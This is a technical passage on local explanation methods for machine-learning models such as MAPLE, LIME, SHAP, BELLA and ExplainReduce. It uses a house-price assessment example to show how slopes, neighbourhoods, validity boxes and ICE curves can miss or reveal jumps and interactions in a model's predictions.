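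Dhurandhar and colleagues reduce this risk by sampling more heavily around the points where the explanation has performed worst so far. In one artificial test with ten features, the correct half-width was 0.1. This strategy gave 0.142 with ten queries per region and 0.1 with 10,000. It should work well where the error grows gradually towards the bad area, but less well where the error jumps, because the error at nearby points doesn't indicate the jump.

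They also prove a lower bound on the probability that the worst error they find is within a margin $\varepsilon$ of the true worst error. For uniform sampling in one region it is

$$1-\exp\bigl(-Q\,F(m+\varepsilon)\bigr),$$

where $m$ is the lowest accuracy anywhere in the full box and $F(m+\varepsilon)$ is the share of the sampled region with accuracy no higher than $m+\varepsilon$. Nobody knows this share in advance, so the researchers estimate it from the sampled points. An area that the sample missed leaves no trace in the estimate, so a high estimated probability is weak reassurance about rare jumps.

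A stronger guarantee is available if the model's output changes by at most $l$ per unit of distance. An explanation that has slopes $\alpha$, matches the model at $x_0$ and may err by up to $\bar\theta$ is then certain to hold within a distance of $\bar\theta/(\lVert\alpha\rVert+l)$ of $x_0$, and calculating this distance requires no queries. The formula doesn't help with tree ensembles, because their outputs jump, which makes $l$ infinite and the guaranteed distance zero.

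The box has the same width on every feature, so a house close to a lot-size threshold gets a small box even if the explanation holds for large changes in living area. An office could run the search separately for each feature, but that would miss failures that occur only when several features change together.

Dhurandhar and colleagues also found that LIME's boxes were typically much wider than SHAP's. This is partly because they applied SHAP's credits to other inputs as if the credits were slopes.

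### How MAPLE fared in later comparisons

Liu, Khandagale and colleagues (2021), in *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning*, tested explanation methods on artificial data. Because they knew how the features were distributed, they could calculate exactly what to expect of one feature given the others, which is usually impossible with real data. They used five measures:

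- Faithfulness is the correlation between a method's scores and the change in the prediction when each feature in turn takes its expected value given the others.
- Monotonicity checks how the effects of features change as they are added in order of their scores.
- ROAR removes the highest-scoring features and retrains the model.
- Shapley correlation compares the scores with the true Shapley values.
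- Infidelity adds noise to the input and compares the change in the output with the change the scores imply. It is the closest of the five to the causal local metric, and lower values are better.

The table gives results for a neural network trained on smooth, curved effects and for a decision tree trained on simulated wine data.

| Measure | SHAP, network | LIME, network | MAPLE, network | SHAP, tree | LIME, tree | MAPLE, tree |
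|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.651 | 0.524 | 0.478 | 0.534 | 0.368 | 0.034 |
| Monotonicity | 0.537 | 0.517 | 0.543 | 0.549 | 0.547 | 0.520 |
| ROAR | 0.455 | 0.432 | 0.432 | 0.780 | 0.738 | 0.818 |
| Shapley correlation | 0.810 | 0.711 | 0.530 | 0.825 | 0.745 | 0.685 |
| Infidelity | 0.050 | 0.053 | 0.019 | 0.234 | 0.234 | 0.234 |

Liu and colleagues describe MAPLE as the most consistent method on the network and suggest this may be because it combines ideas from three kinds of explanation. Calling it the most consistent is generous, since it had the best infidelity but ranked third or fourth on the other measures. SHAPR, a version of SHAP that allows for correlated features, came first on three measures and no lower than third on the other two.

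Even the infidelity result is hard to interpret. L2X, a method that selects informative features, had the second-lowest infidelity (0.025), although its scores had essentially no correlation with the true Shapley values. An explanation can therefore have low infidelity on this dataset without being good, perhaps because small scores produce little error when the model's output changes little.

On the tree, MAPLE's faithfulness was barely above that of random scores. Its result on simulated forest-fire data was similar, 0.080 against 0.571 for SHAP. This is probably because a tree's output changes only in jumps. MAPLE's neighbourhood tends to stop at a jump, so the slope inside it is close to zero, while replacing a feature with its expected value can move the input across the jump. This cannot be the whole explanation, since MAPLE's scores for the wine tree still had a correlation of 0.685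 with the Shapley values and did best on ROAR. Even so, MAPLE's slopes are an unreliable guide to which single change would most affect a tree's prediction.

MAPLE did better than LIME when features were strongly correlated. On the network trained on linear data, LIME's faithfulness fell by as much as 90 per cent as the correlation approached 1. MAPLE's faithfulness stayed fairly stable on the curved and stepped datasets. MAPLE also took only 3.2 seconds to explain 100 predictions, compared with 28 seconds for LIME.

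*BELLA* (Radulovic, Bifet and Suchanek, 2023) sorts the training points by distance from the input and fits a short linear equation to the nearest ones, trying larger and larger groups. It keeps the group with the highest lower confidence limit on accuracy. This favours large groups, because more points make the estimate of accuracy more certain. In one example, BELLA explained a telecom customer's predicted value of $551 with a four-feature equation that gave $557, and the same equation covered 476 other customers.

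Radulovic and colleagues explained a neural network on 12 datasets. They measured accuracy only at the explained input, so SHAP, whose feature attributions sum to the prediction by construction, had zero error on all 12. MAPLE was the most accurate of the other methods. When errors were scaled to be comparable across datasets, its average error was 0.02, compared with 0.05 for BELLA and 0.10 for LIME. On the real-estate data, the errors were 1.48 for MAPLE, 2.01 for BELLA and 4.97 for LIME.

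MAPLE's explanations were long, however. It used all 81 features on a dataset about superconductors, where BELLA used 14 on average, and all or nearly all features on most of the other datasets. It used fewer in the experiments by Plumb and colleagues, about 20 of 102 on Crimes and two or three of 14 on Day. A neural network's predictions contain no random noise, so even a weak feature may improve the fit slightly, and MAPLE would then keep it because it selects features by accuracy alone. A small penalty per feature would be an easy fix.

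MAPLE's explanations also varied more between similar inputs than BELLA's. The similarity between an input's explanation and those of its five nearest neighbours averaged 0.66 for MAPLE and 0.85 for BELLA, where 1 means identical. BELLA is stable partly because it uses large groups of training points. On a dataset about wind it used all of them, so it gave nearly every input the same equation, as a global regression would.

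Radulovic and colleagues also report that BELLA's explanations apply to 49.5 per cent of the training points on average, MAPLE's to 24.6 per cent and LIME's to 3.8 per cent. For MAPLE they counted every point with a non-zero weight, and for BELLA every point in the group. These figures measure how much data went into each explanation. Measuring how far the explanations hold would also require the error at each of those points.

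### Which stored explanation fits a new input?

An office with hundreds of thousands of houses might prefer to publish a few well-checked explanations and reuse them. It would have to decide which explanations to keep and which, if any, applies to a given house.

Ribeiro and colleagues addressed the first decision with SP-LIME, which picks a small set of explanations for a person to read. It runs LIME on every input in a dataset and records the absolute size $W_{ij}$ of feature $j$'s coefficient for input $i$. The importance of a feature is $I_j=\sqrt{\sum_i W_{ij}}$, and the value of a set $V$ of explanations is the total importance of the features that appear in it:

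$$c(V)=\sum_j I_j\,\mathbb{1}\bigl[\text{some } i\in V \text{ has } W_{ij}>0\bigr].$$

A greedy algorithm repeatedly adds the explanation that increases this total most, until it has as many explanations as a person is willing to read. An explanation adds nothing to the total if the chosen explanations already use all of its features.

In one experiment, people chose between two classifiers that sorted messages about Christianity from messages about atheism. The first scored 94.0 per cent on held-out messages from the same source but only 57.3 per cent on web pages from elsewhere, because it relied on details such as message headers. The second scored 88.6 and 69.0 per cent. Each participant saw explanations of six messages. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) reports that 75 per cent identified the classifier that would work better elsewhere when the messages were chosen at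 random. Ribeiro and colleagues found that choosing the messages with SP-LIME improved the result considerably.

The same survey notes that explaining every input first takes a lot of computing time. Ribeiro and colleagues needed just under three seconds on a laptop to explain one prediction from a forest of 1,000 trees. At that speed, explaining the predictions for Cook County's 1.9 million parcels would take about two months.

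SP-LIME is also a poor basis for reusing explanations. It selects them to cover features rather than inputs, so the selection doesn't indicate which explanation applies to a new house. It also ignores the signs of the coefficients. If a larger lot raises prices in one suburb and lowers them in another, SP-LIME treats two explanations that use the same features as duplicates and may show only one. Plumb and colleagues add that a set of local explanations cannot reveal a global pattern that none of them captures.

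"Model Agnostic Supervised Local Explanations" proposes storing each MAPLE explanation with its local training distribution. For a new input, one uses the explanation whose distribution makes that input most likely. If the input is unlikely under all the distributions, no stored explanation should apply. If it is about equally likely under several, any of their explanations may be usable.

A new house is usually not one of the training points, so the weights do not give it a probability directly. A simple solution is to substitute the new input for the training point $x_i$ in MAPLE's weight formula. The six-point example, where the outcome jumps from 0 to 1 at 0.5, shows why this can work better than distance. Suppose the office has stored explanations for the inputs 0.3 and 0.8, and a new input is 0.51. The explanation for 0.3 is nearer but wrongly predicts 0. Because 0.51 never shares a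 leaf with 0.3, its weight under that explanation is zero, while its weight under the explanation for 0.8 is 1/3. Choosing the explanation with the larger weight therefore gives the correct prediction, 1.

Deciding when to refuse to apply an explanation to a new input is harder. The outermost leaves of a tree have no outer edge, so an input of 50 falls in the same leaves as 0.9 and also gets a weight of 1/3. A forest would likewise put a 30,000-square-foot mansion in the same leaves as the largest houses in its training data, and the office would apply their slope to it. The office should therefore also check that the new input lies within the range of the explanation's heavily weighted neighbours. It would need a threshold for "unlikely" too, but the weights have no fixed scale because they shrink as leaves get larger. Plumb and colleagues did not test the proposal in an experiment.

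The boxes of Dhurandhar and colleagues provide a clearer rule. A stored explanation applies to any input inside its box, and an input outside every box needs a new explanation. On HELOC, a home-equity credit dataset with 23 features, the boxes covered the data with about a tenth as many explanations and less than 20 per cent as many queries as LIME would have needed to explain each case separately. The office could use leaf weights to choose an explanation and a box to decide whether to refuse.

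### Reducing hundreds of explanations to five

ExplainReduce, introduced by Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki (2025), in *EXPLAINREDUCE*, selects explanations by the inputs they cover. It starts with a large set of local models $g_1,\dots,g_m$ from a method such as LIME. An explanation covers an input if its error there is at most $\varepsilon$, and the coverage of a set $S$ is the share of inputs that at least one member covers:

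$$C(S,\varepsilon)=\frac{1}{n}\,\Bigl|\bigl\{\,j:\ \min_{i\in S}\ell\bigl(g_i(x_j),\hat y_j\bigr)\le\varepsilon\,\bigr\}\Bigr| ,$$

where $\hat y_j$ is the explained model's prediction for input $j$ and $\ell$ is the error. Like SP-LIME, it builds the set greedily. Suppose there are six houses and room for two explanations. Explanation A covers houses 1, 2, 3 and 4, B covers 1, 2 and 5, and C covers 3, 4 and 6. The algorithm takes A first because it covers most, and can then reach only five houses, whereas B and C together cover all six. A standard theorem guarantees that the greedy choice achieves at least 63 per cent of the best possible coverage, and Seppäläinen and colleagues found that it came close to the best in practice.

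ExplainReduce was also tested with a version that minimises the average error, and a balanced version that gives equal weight to coverage and error reduction. Across 12 datasets, as few as five explanations often matched the accuracy of the full set of 500 on new data. The balanced version had almost the same coverage as the version designed to maximise coverage. ExplainReduce and SP-LIME took seconds, while two other ways of combining explanations took hundreds or thousands of seconds.

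For a dataset of simulated particle collisions, the method reduced 500 explanations of a random forest to four. The forest distinguished sprays of particles produced by quarks from those produced by gluons. The four explanations agreed with what physicists expect; for example, wider sprays generally counted as evidence for gluons. Four equations, each with a list of the cases it covers, are much closer to a global explanation than MAPLE's choice of features is.

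The coverage measure has the same weakness as any test at a single input, though. Suppose a model's house prices range from $100,000 to $200,000 and the permitted error is $10,000. Five constant explanations, at $110,000, $130,000, $150,000, $170,000 and $190,000, cover every house even though none of them has a slope. ExplainReduce starts from real local explanations, so it is unlikely to choose such a set, but an explanation can still cover a distant house by coincidence.

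Instability, a second measure in the paper, is a better guide to how far from its input an explanation holds. It applies each input's explanation to the five nearest real inputs and averages the errors. It is similar to the causal local metric but uses real neighbours instead of random draws. Small sets of explanations chosen by ExplainReduce did about as well on instability as the full set.

Assigning explanations to new inputs remains a weak point. ExplainReduce gives a new input the explanation that best fits its nearest training point, measured by straight-line distance. On Adult, an income dataset, a single global linear model covered only about 60 per cent of the cases but predicted the explained model's output on new data better than even the full set of local explanations. The local explanations did better on the training data, where ExplainReduce could match each case to its best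 explanation, so poor matching is probably part of the problem.

Seppäläinen and colleagues recommend using whatever distance suits the data. Leaf weights from a forest fitted to the explained model's predictions would be a natural choice, because they separate inputs on opposite sides of a jump in those predictions. The office could then run the model on the new house and withhold the explanation if its prediction differed from the model's by more than $\varepsilon$. A close match at one house would not prove that the explanation's slopes were right, so the office should also compare the two predictions at a few similar houses.

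## Checking a local explanation with the training points behind it

Suppose MAPLE gives the owner of the 9,900-square-foot lot a slope of zero for lot size. The model may ignore lot size altogether, or its predictions may be flat just below the $50,000 step at 10,000 square feet. To tell these cases apart, Plumb and colleagues propose looking at the training points that MAPLE used to fit the line, because a jump can affect which points those are even when it doesn't change the slope.

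### What a slope of zero can mean

If a model doesn't use a feature, a good local explanation should give that feature a coefficient of zero. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) proves that the standard version of LIME for tabular data does this, apart from sampling noise. This version divides each feature's range into bins, four by default, and its coefficients describe the effect of being in the same bin as the input.

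LIME can also give a coefficient of zero to a feature the model uses, so a zero doesn't show that the model ignores the feature. Garreau and von Luxburg show that all of LIME's coefficients shrink to zero as its neighbourhood narrows, whatever the model. The number of bins can also bring the coefficients close to zero. They explained a linear model with ten features at an input near the middle of evenly spread data. The coefficients were clearly different from zero with four bins per feature but nearly vanished with five, because the input then fell in the central bin and the effects of the bins above and below it cancelled out.

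Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022), in *s-LIME*, found such zeros when explaining a random forest trained on wine data. The features had non-zero scores at LIME's default width of 0.75, but every score was zero at a width of 0.1. Almost all the weight had fallen on the input itself, so the regression had nothing to compare it with. Their method, s-LIME, avoids this by drawing artificial inputs at distances that match the chosen width. As the width shrinks, its coefficients approach the true slopes for a smooth model, but they still approach zero for a random forest, because a forest's output is flat between splits. Gaudel and colleagues call these zeros mathematically consistent but useless, and suggest using a wider neighbourhood or a rule instead.

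A nonzero coefficient can mislead too. LIME's default weights depend on how many features put two inputs in different bins, not on how far apart the inputs are. Garreau and von Luxburg show that a feature can therefore get a positive coefficient where the model is flat, if the model's output has a bump far away that lines up with the input along that feature.

MAPLE also produces zeros by giving no slope to features outside the top $d$. An owner would reasonably read a missing slope as no effect. The training points can still help, because their weights can depend on features outside the top $d$.

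### How each kind of neighbourhood goes wrong

Suppose a single feature runs from 0 to 1, and the outcome is 0 when the feature is below 0.5 and 1 when it is above. A supervised neighbourhood stops at the jump, as in the six-point example, so the outcome is constant within it. The local coefficient is therefore zero at every input, even though the feature completely determines the outcome.

A neighbourhood based on distance can straddle the jump. Take an input exactly at 0.5 and points spread evenly over a distance $h$ on each side. The slope of the fitted line is the covariance of the feature and the outcome, divided by the variance of the feature. Half the points have an outcome of 1, and they lie $h/2$ above the centre on average, so the covariance is $h/4$. The variance of an even spread is $h^2/3$. The slope is therefore

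$$\hat\beta=\frac{h/4}{h^2/3}=\frac{3}{4h}.$$

This gives 7.5 for $h=0.1$ and 3.75 for $h=0.2$, although the function has neither slope anywhere.

If the input lies at a distance $\delta$ from the jump, the same calculation gives

$$\hat\beta=\frac{3}{4h}\left(1-\frac{\delta^2}{h^2}\right)\quad\text{for } h>\delta,$$

and zero for narrower windows. At 0.45, where $\delta=0.05$, the slope is zero up to $h=0.05$, 5.6 at $h=0.1$ and 3.5 at $h=0.2$. It peaks when $h$ is about 1.7 times $\delta$. Refitting at several widths is therefore a crude way to detect a jump. On a straight line the slope is the same at every width, while a jump makes it rise from zero and then fall.

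A user can't do this with MAPLE's slope alone, but also has the list of neighbours. If the neighbourhood stopped at a jump, the user can see where it stopped from the neighbours' positions.

### Two diagnostics

Plumb and colleagues use the neighbours in two ways:

1. Take the training points with the most weight at the input, and draw a boxplot of each feature's values across them. (The box covers the middle half of the values, with a line at the median, and the whiskers show the spread of the rest.) Then compare the input's own value with the box. If most of the neighbours lie on one side, a jump may have cut the neighbourhood short on the other.
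2. Move the input through the feature's range in small steps, holding the other features fixed, and draw a new boxplot at each step. Where the effect is smooth, the boxes move along with the input. Near a jump, their edges stay fixed as the input approaches and then change abruptly as it crosses.

The six-point example, with its jump at 0.5, shows why both are useful. The table uses the two original trees. Some rows add up to less than 1 because a neighbour has the same value as the input.

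| Input | Range of neighbours | Weight below the input | Weight above the input | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.1 to 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 to 0.45 | 0.17 | 0.42 | 0 |
| 0.48 | 0.1 to 0.45 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.52 | 0.55 to 0.9 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.55 to 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0.55 to 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

At 0.48 and 0.52, every neighbour lies on the side away from the jump, so a boxplot would give a warning. At 0.3, the neighbours surround the input and the boxplot gives no warning, although the jump is only 0.2 away. The sweep detects the jump because the range of neighbours is the same for every input up to 0.5 and then changes completely. The last row is a false alarm, since all the neighbours of 0.95 lie below it because the data end at 0.9.

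### Why boundaries stay fixed at a jump

Trees also split where the true relationship is a straight line, so a boundary is evidence of a jump only if different trees put it in the same place. Banerjee and McKeague (2007), in *Confidence sets for split points in decision trees*, studied how precisely data determine the best single split. At a true jump, the error in the split's location shrinks almost in inverse proportion to the number of training points, so eight times as much data makes the location about eight times as precise. On a smooth curve, the error shrinks only with the cube root of that number, so the same increase makes the location about twice as precise.

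The difference is already large in small samples. For a line with a slope of 1, 200 evenly spread points and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, their formula gives the first split a standard deviation of about 0.05. A large jump fixes the split to within one or two gaps between neighbouring points, which average only 0.005. Since a forest grows each tree on a different sample, its boundaries should scatter along a slope and cluster at a jump. This is only a rough guide to a forest, because the formula covers one split on one feature, and Banerjee and McKeague note that the ordinary bootstrap, which forests use to draw their samples, doesn't correctly reproduce the uncertainty of a split.

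Boundaries can also gather where the outcome changes smoothly. For the curve $x^2$ between $-1$ and 1, the best single split is at either $-0.71$ or 0.71, so many trees will make their first split near one of these values. The curve is smooth at both, and Banerjee and McKeague point out that neither split has a natural interpretation, because the curve has no overall trend. Where a smooth curve rises or falls overall, they regard the best split as a useful summary. Ecologists used such splits in the Florida Everglades to identify phosphorus levels associated with declines in certain species. Boundaries on smooth curves make it harder to check a slope, so it helps to compare the outcomes on the two sides of a boundary before calling it a jump.

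### The test on three functions

Plumb and colleagues tried the diagnostics on simulated data with 200 training points and five features. Only one feature affected the outcome, and the relationship was a straight line, a steep S-curve or a step. They added noise of 0.1 to the outcome. They plotted the 20 most influential training points for inputs across the active feature's range, and repeated the experiment 10 times.

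With the straight line, the influential points surrounded the input and moved along with it. With the step, they stopped at the jump, so they lay increasingly to one side of the input as it approached. Once the input had crossed the jump, the influential points switched to the other side of it too. The S-curve gave a similar pattern, but the switch was less abrupt because a tree can split anywhere on the steep part.

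The experiment shows that the diagnostics can distinguish a jump from a line under favourable conditions, but not how often they would be right in practice. The paper gives no error rates for missed jumps or false alarms, and ten repeats are too few to estimate them. A method that succeeded in all ten could still plausibly have a true failure rate as high as 26 per cent. The experiment also had only one active feature, so it couldn't include a jump that depends on a second feature.

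The paper doesn't include a case with real data either. One of its NIPS reviewers pointed out that the plots covered only simulated data and asked for similar figures on real data.

### False alarms

The simplest cause of a skewed boxplot is the edge of the data. If a house has the largest lot in the county, all its neighbours in the training data have smaller lots, so its boxplot looks the same as one for a house below a jump. The sweep doesn't help, because there are no sales beyond the edge. But it is easy to check whether the data continue past the input, and if they don't, the skew is not evidence of a jump.

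Uneven density has a similar effect inside the data. Suppose that 90 of the 100 sales closest to a house in lot size have smaller lots. Even if the trees never split on lot size nearby, about nine-tenths of the neighbours will have smaller lots. A feature that the model ignores can also look skewed. If that feature is the year of construction, the neighbours of a house built in 2008 may come from every decade, and nearly all of them will be older. The box is then about as wide as the box for the whole training set, which suggests that the trees are not using the feature. A narrow, one-sided box is better evidence of a jump.

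Some boundaries come from noise. *A Random Forest Guided Tour* (2015) describes the known tendency of regression trees to split on uninformative features near the edge of the group of points being divided. It cites Ishwaran's argument that this is desirable, because most of the points stay together and later splits can recover from the bad one. The tendency is mostly harmless for this check, since the neighbourhood stays wide along an irrelevant feature, but a house near the end of that feature's range can still end up beside a meaningless boundary.

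*Stabilizing the Splits through Minimax Decision Trees* (2025) takes a less favourable view. In its simulations, splits chosen to reduce variance cut off tiny groups more often as the noise became more prone to extreme values, and almost always with the most extreme noise. One lopsided split then led to more further down the tree. House prices include occasional extreme sales, so one mansion could create such a boundary. The paper's alternative method keeps splits closer to the middle, which may make trees more stable. It wouldn't clearly help here, though, because a spurious boundary in the middle of the range affects more houses than one at the end.

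A better remedy may be to stop splitting sooner. In *On Stopping Rules and Spatial Adaptation for CART*, Xu, Cai and Tan (2026) compare two stopping rules for single trees. One lets the tree split as long as each new group has a minimum number of points. The other stops when the best split reduces the variance by less than a set threshold. Where the true function is flat, the minimum-size rule keeps splitting on noise. Xu and colleagues prove that, with one feature, this rule cannot choose the right neighbourhood width at both of two inputs where the function differs in smoothness. The threshold rule can do so under certain conditions.

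If a forest used the threshold rule, its trees would leave flat stretches unsplit, and the boundary at a jump would be easier to see. Neighbourhoods would also be wider, so the skew would appear farther from the jump. The proofs cover trees that predict with averages rather than local linear models, so someone would still have to test this for MAPLE.

Correlated features make it hard to tell which one is responsible for a skew. Larger houses tend to stand on larger lots. If the neighbours of the 9,900-square-foot lot all have less than 10,000 square feet of land, their living areas will also tend to be small, and both boxplots may be skewed although only lot size has a jump. The trees may split on living area because it separates the expensive lots almost as well as lot size does. The office can change one feature at a time and rerun the model, but if the correlation is strong, some of the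 houses it invents will be unlike any real one.

An alarm can also be wrong for a particular house even when it is right about the model in general. Suppose the town permits a second dwelling only in one zone, which contains 30 per cent of the houses. Across the town, prices still rise by an average of $15,000 at 10,000 square feet, so many trees may split on lot size before they split on zone. A house outside the zone will have neighbours only on its own side of 10,000, even though its price does not jump there. Finding the zones where an effect applies requires a search for interactions, which the boxplots do not provide.

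### Missed jumps

The check can reveal only the jumps that the forest has found. When a tree divides a group of $N$ points into $N_L$ on the left and $N_R$ on the right, Xu and colleagues measure the benefit by

$$\hat\Delta=\frac{N_LN_R}{N\,n}\,(\bar Y_L-\bar Y_R)^2,$$

where $n$ is the size of the whole training set and $\bar Y_L$ and $\bar Y_R$ are the average outcomes on each side. The benefit depends on how many points lie beyond the jump as well as on its height.

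Suppose there are 200 sales, prices jump by $50,000, and other price differences act as noise with a standard deviation of $50,000. With 100 sales on each side, splitting at the jump improves the fit about 50 times as much as a typical split on pure noise. With only four sales beyond the jump, it improves the fit about four times as much. The tree chooses the best of hundreds of possible splits, and noise alone can easily produce one that good. If each leaf must have at least ten points, the tree cannot split there. The owner of a 9,900-square-foot lot would then see balanced neighbours and a slope near zero, with no sign of the jump.

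More data near the jump would help. If MAPLE is explaining another model, the office can create this data by changing the lot sizes of real houses, running the model on them and adding the results to the forest's training data. The model's predictions contain no random noise, so even a few extra points beyond the threshold make the jump easier to find.

Pure interactions are harder for trees to find, and Xu and colleagues exclude them by assumption.

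The boxplot on its own also misses jumps that the forest has found, as at 0.3 in the six-point example. If the trees leave the whole stretch from 0 to 0.5 undivided, an input at 0.45 has 90 per cent of its neighbours below it, while an input at 0.25 has half on each side. At 0.25, the zero is correct for a small change, but if the owner plans a large one, only the sweep gives a warning.

### Replacing judgement by eye

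Plumb and colleagues set no threshold for how much skew is too much, so two people could read the same boxplot differently. A whole county would also have too many plots for anyone to inspect. With ten features, Cook County's 1.9 million parcels would need 19 million boxplots, even before any sweeps.

A simple score could replace the first look. The following is an illustration, not a method from the MAPLE paper, and nobody has validated it. For feature $j$, subtract the weight of the neighbours below the input from the weight of those above it:

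$$S_j(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i(x)\,\operatorname{sign}(x_{ij}-x_j).$$

The score is $-1$ if all the neighbours lie below the input, 1 if they all lie above, and 0 if they balance. Comparing it with a second score corrects for edges and uneven density. The second score uses the $m$ training points closest to the input on that feature alone, weighted equally, where $m$ is the number of training points within the range that the neighbours cover on that feature. The difference between the two scores measures the skew that the position of the data does not explain.

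| Input | Score of MAPLE's neighbours | Score of the closest points | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.48 | −1 | −0.33 | −0.67 |
| 0.52 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 0.95 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

In the six-point example, the correction removes the false alarm at 0.95 and keeps the alarms at 0.48 and 0.52. It also works for an ignored feature, because the neighbours then cover nearly the whole range, so the comparison uses nearly all the training points and the two scores are almost equal. The correction does not help with correlated features or jumps that the forest missed.

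Chance limits how sensitive the score can be. If 20 neighbours have equal weight and each is equally likely to fall on either side of the input, the score will be at least 0.5 in size about 4 per cent of the time. With five independent features, the chance that at least one reaches this level is about 19 per cent. With 102 features, as in the Crimes data, it is about 99 per cent.

An office should therefore set its threshold by testing the score on data without jumps. For instance, it could fit a straight-line model to its house prices, add realistic noise to the model's predictions, train a new forest on these simulated prices, and see how large the scores get.

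When the score raises an alarm, the office can run its model just below and just above the suspected boundary, keeping everything else about the house the same. If the prediction barely changes, the alarm was false for that house. The check takes only two runs of the model and also gives the size of any jump.

An office that can run its model may not need the neighbours, because it can plot the house's predicted price as lot size changes. Trying 100 values for each of ten features takes 1,000 runs, and the curve would show a jump even if a forest had missed it. Partial dependence plots average such curves over many cases. *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?* (2023) describes them as a global tool that can also explain a single case. The average can hide a jump that affects only some houses, so the individual house's curve is better for this purpose.

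For a single explanation, the direct curve is probably the better first check. The neighbours become more useful when changing one feature would produce an unrealistic house, because every neighbour is a real house. They also take almost no extra computation once MAPLE has calculated its weights, so they can help identify houses that need a closer look.

### Later tests of a zero coefficient

Later researchers have tested MAPLE's coefficients and other methods' zeros, but not the skew check. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (Koriche, Lagniez and Tran, 2026) compares MAPLE and LIME with two new methods that limit an explanation to $k$ features and make it match the model exactly at the input. MAPLE consistently used more than $k$ features and often failed to match the model's prediction.

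Their main measure, relevance error, tests coefficients of zero more directly. It is the average squared difference between the model's prediction for the original input and its predictions for other inputs to which the explanation assigns the same value. A feature with a coefficient of zero can vary freely among these inputs, so the error rises if changing that feature makes the model's prediction jump in a way the explanation doesn't show.

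However, the increase may be too small to notice. Koriche and colleagues convert every feature to a yes-or-no value and scale predictions to run from $-1$ to 1. Suppose a jump of $50,000 is a tenth of the range of predicted prices, and about 12 per cent of the test inputs fall on the other side of it, as they would at one moderately local setting. The jump then adds only about 0.001 to the error, whose maximum is 1. Someone must also choose a lot-size threshold for the yes-or-no values in advance, which is difficult when the location of the jump is in question.

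Averages can also hide errors near the input. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) reports an experiment in which a surrogate agreed with the explained model much less near the input than across the whole neighbourhood. Most of the sampled points were further away, where the fit was better. The paper recommends keeping the average but also examining the input and any region that matters for how the explanation will be used. For someone planning to enlarge the 9,900-square-foot lot, that region includes lots above 10,000 square feet.

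In *Guarantee Regions for Local Explanations*, Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2024) tested zeros directly. Their method searches for a large box around an input in which a surrogate stays within a permitted error of the model. Unlike Ecertify's centred boxes, these can extend further on one side of the input than on the other. For the 9,900-square-foot lot, the box could include all the smaller lots and would stop near 10,000 square feet, the limit the owner needs to know.

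To confirm a box, the method draws random points inside it and checks that the surrogate is accurate at every one. About 460 successes in a row give 99 per cent confidence that the surrogate is accurate in at least 99 per cent of the box, though the remaining 1 per cent can still contain a jump. The method requires somewhat more successes than this because it tests many boxes.

Havasi and colleagues trained random forests on five small datasets and picked an important feature in each. They then built a linear surrogate that gave this feature a coefficient of zero. They compared the surrogate with a version of the forest that ignored the feature, and with the original forest, which used it. On all five datasets, the boxes were much narrower along the feature when the forest used it. One box on the Boston housing data was small even though the forest ignored the feature, probably because the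 search failed to find a larger one.

The cases were fairly easy to tell apart, though, because Havasi and colleagues kept only inputs that were near the forest's decision boundary and whose false zero failed over more than 30 per cent of the feature's range. They report no error rate for a fixed cut-off. The result shows that a region of validity can expose a false zero, but a narrow jump or a small effect would be a harder test.

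The search also takes many runs of the model. With a linear surrogate, it took an average of 75,000 per input on the Boston data, which have 13 features. At that rate, checking every parcel in Cook County would take more than 140 billion runs. An assessor's office could use the skew score to choose which houses to check, but it would then miss any jumps at houses the score did not flag. It should therefore also check a random sample of unflagged houses. If it found no hidden jumps among 300 of them, it could be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of unflagged houses had detectable jumps.

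## Finding regions where a feature's effect changes

If the town permits second dwellings only in the zone with 30 per cent of its houses, the $50,000 step at 10,000 square feet is an interaction between lot size and zone. The assessor's office has to find this interaction before it can tell the owner of a 9,900-square-foot lot whether the step matters.

### One curve per house

An individual conditional expectation curve, or ICE curve, shows how the prediction for one case changes as a single feature varies and the others stay fixed. For house $i$ and feature $j$ it is

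$$\hat f_j^{(i)}(t)=\hat f\bigl(t,\;x_{-j}^{(i)}\bigr),$$

where $t$ is the trial value and $x_{-j}^{(i)}$ contains the house's other features. Partial dependence is the average of these curves:

$$\text{PD}_j(t)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \hat f_j^{(i)}(t).$$

In the town, 30 per cent of the ICE curves for lot size step up by $50,000 and the rest are flat. The partial dependence curve steps up by $15,000, which is wrong for every house. The spread of the curves shows that the effect differs between houses. If the office shifts each curve to start from zero at 9,000 square feet, the curves coincide up to 10,000 square feet. Beyond that, their standard deviation is about $22,900.

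The shift is needed because curves that differ only in height don't indicate an interaction. If lot size adds the same amount to the price of cheap and expensive houses, their curves are parallel.

An average curve can hide an effect completely. Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, introduced ICE curves with a simulation in which

$$Y=0.2X_1-5X_2+10X_2\,\mathbb 1[X_3\ge 0]+\text{noise}.$$

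The slope for $X_2$ is $-5$ when $X_3$ is negative and 5 otherwise. The two cases are equally common, so a boosted model's partial dependence curve was almost flat, even though its ICE curves clearly rose or fell. In the Boston housing data, the average curve for the age of a census tract's homes was also nearly flat. But when Goldstein and colleagues coloured the individual curves by number of rooms, they found that the predicted price tended to rise with age in tracts with larger homes and fall in the others.

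They had to guess which feature to colour by, which becomes impractical with dozens of features. ICE curves can also include impossible cases. *VINE* (Britton, 2019) gives the example of health records, where a curve for height would include predictions for children six feet tall. Accumulated local effects reduce this problem. They divide a feature's range into short intervals, measure how the prediction changes across each interval using only the cases that already fall in it, and add up the average changes.

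### Separating main effects from interactions

The functional ANOVA decomposition makes the idea of an interaction precise. It writes a prediction as a constant, plus an effect for each feature, plus an effect for each pair, and so on:

$$f(x)=g_0+\sum_j g_j(x_j)+\sum_{j<k}g_{jk}(x_j,x_k)+\dots$$

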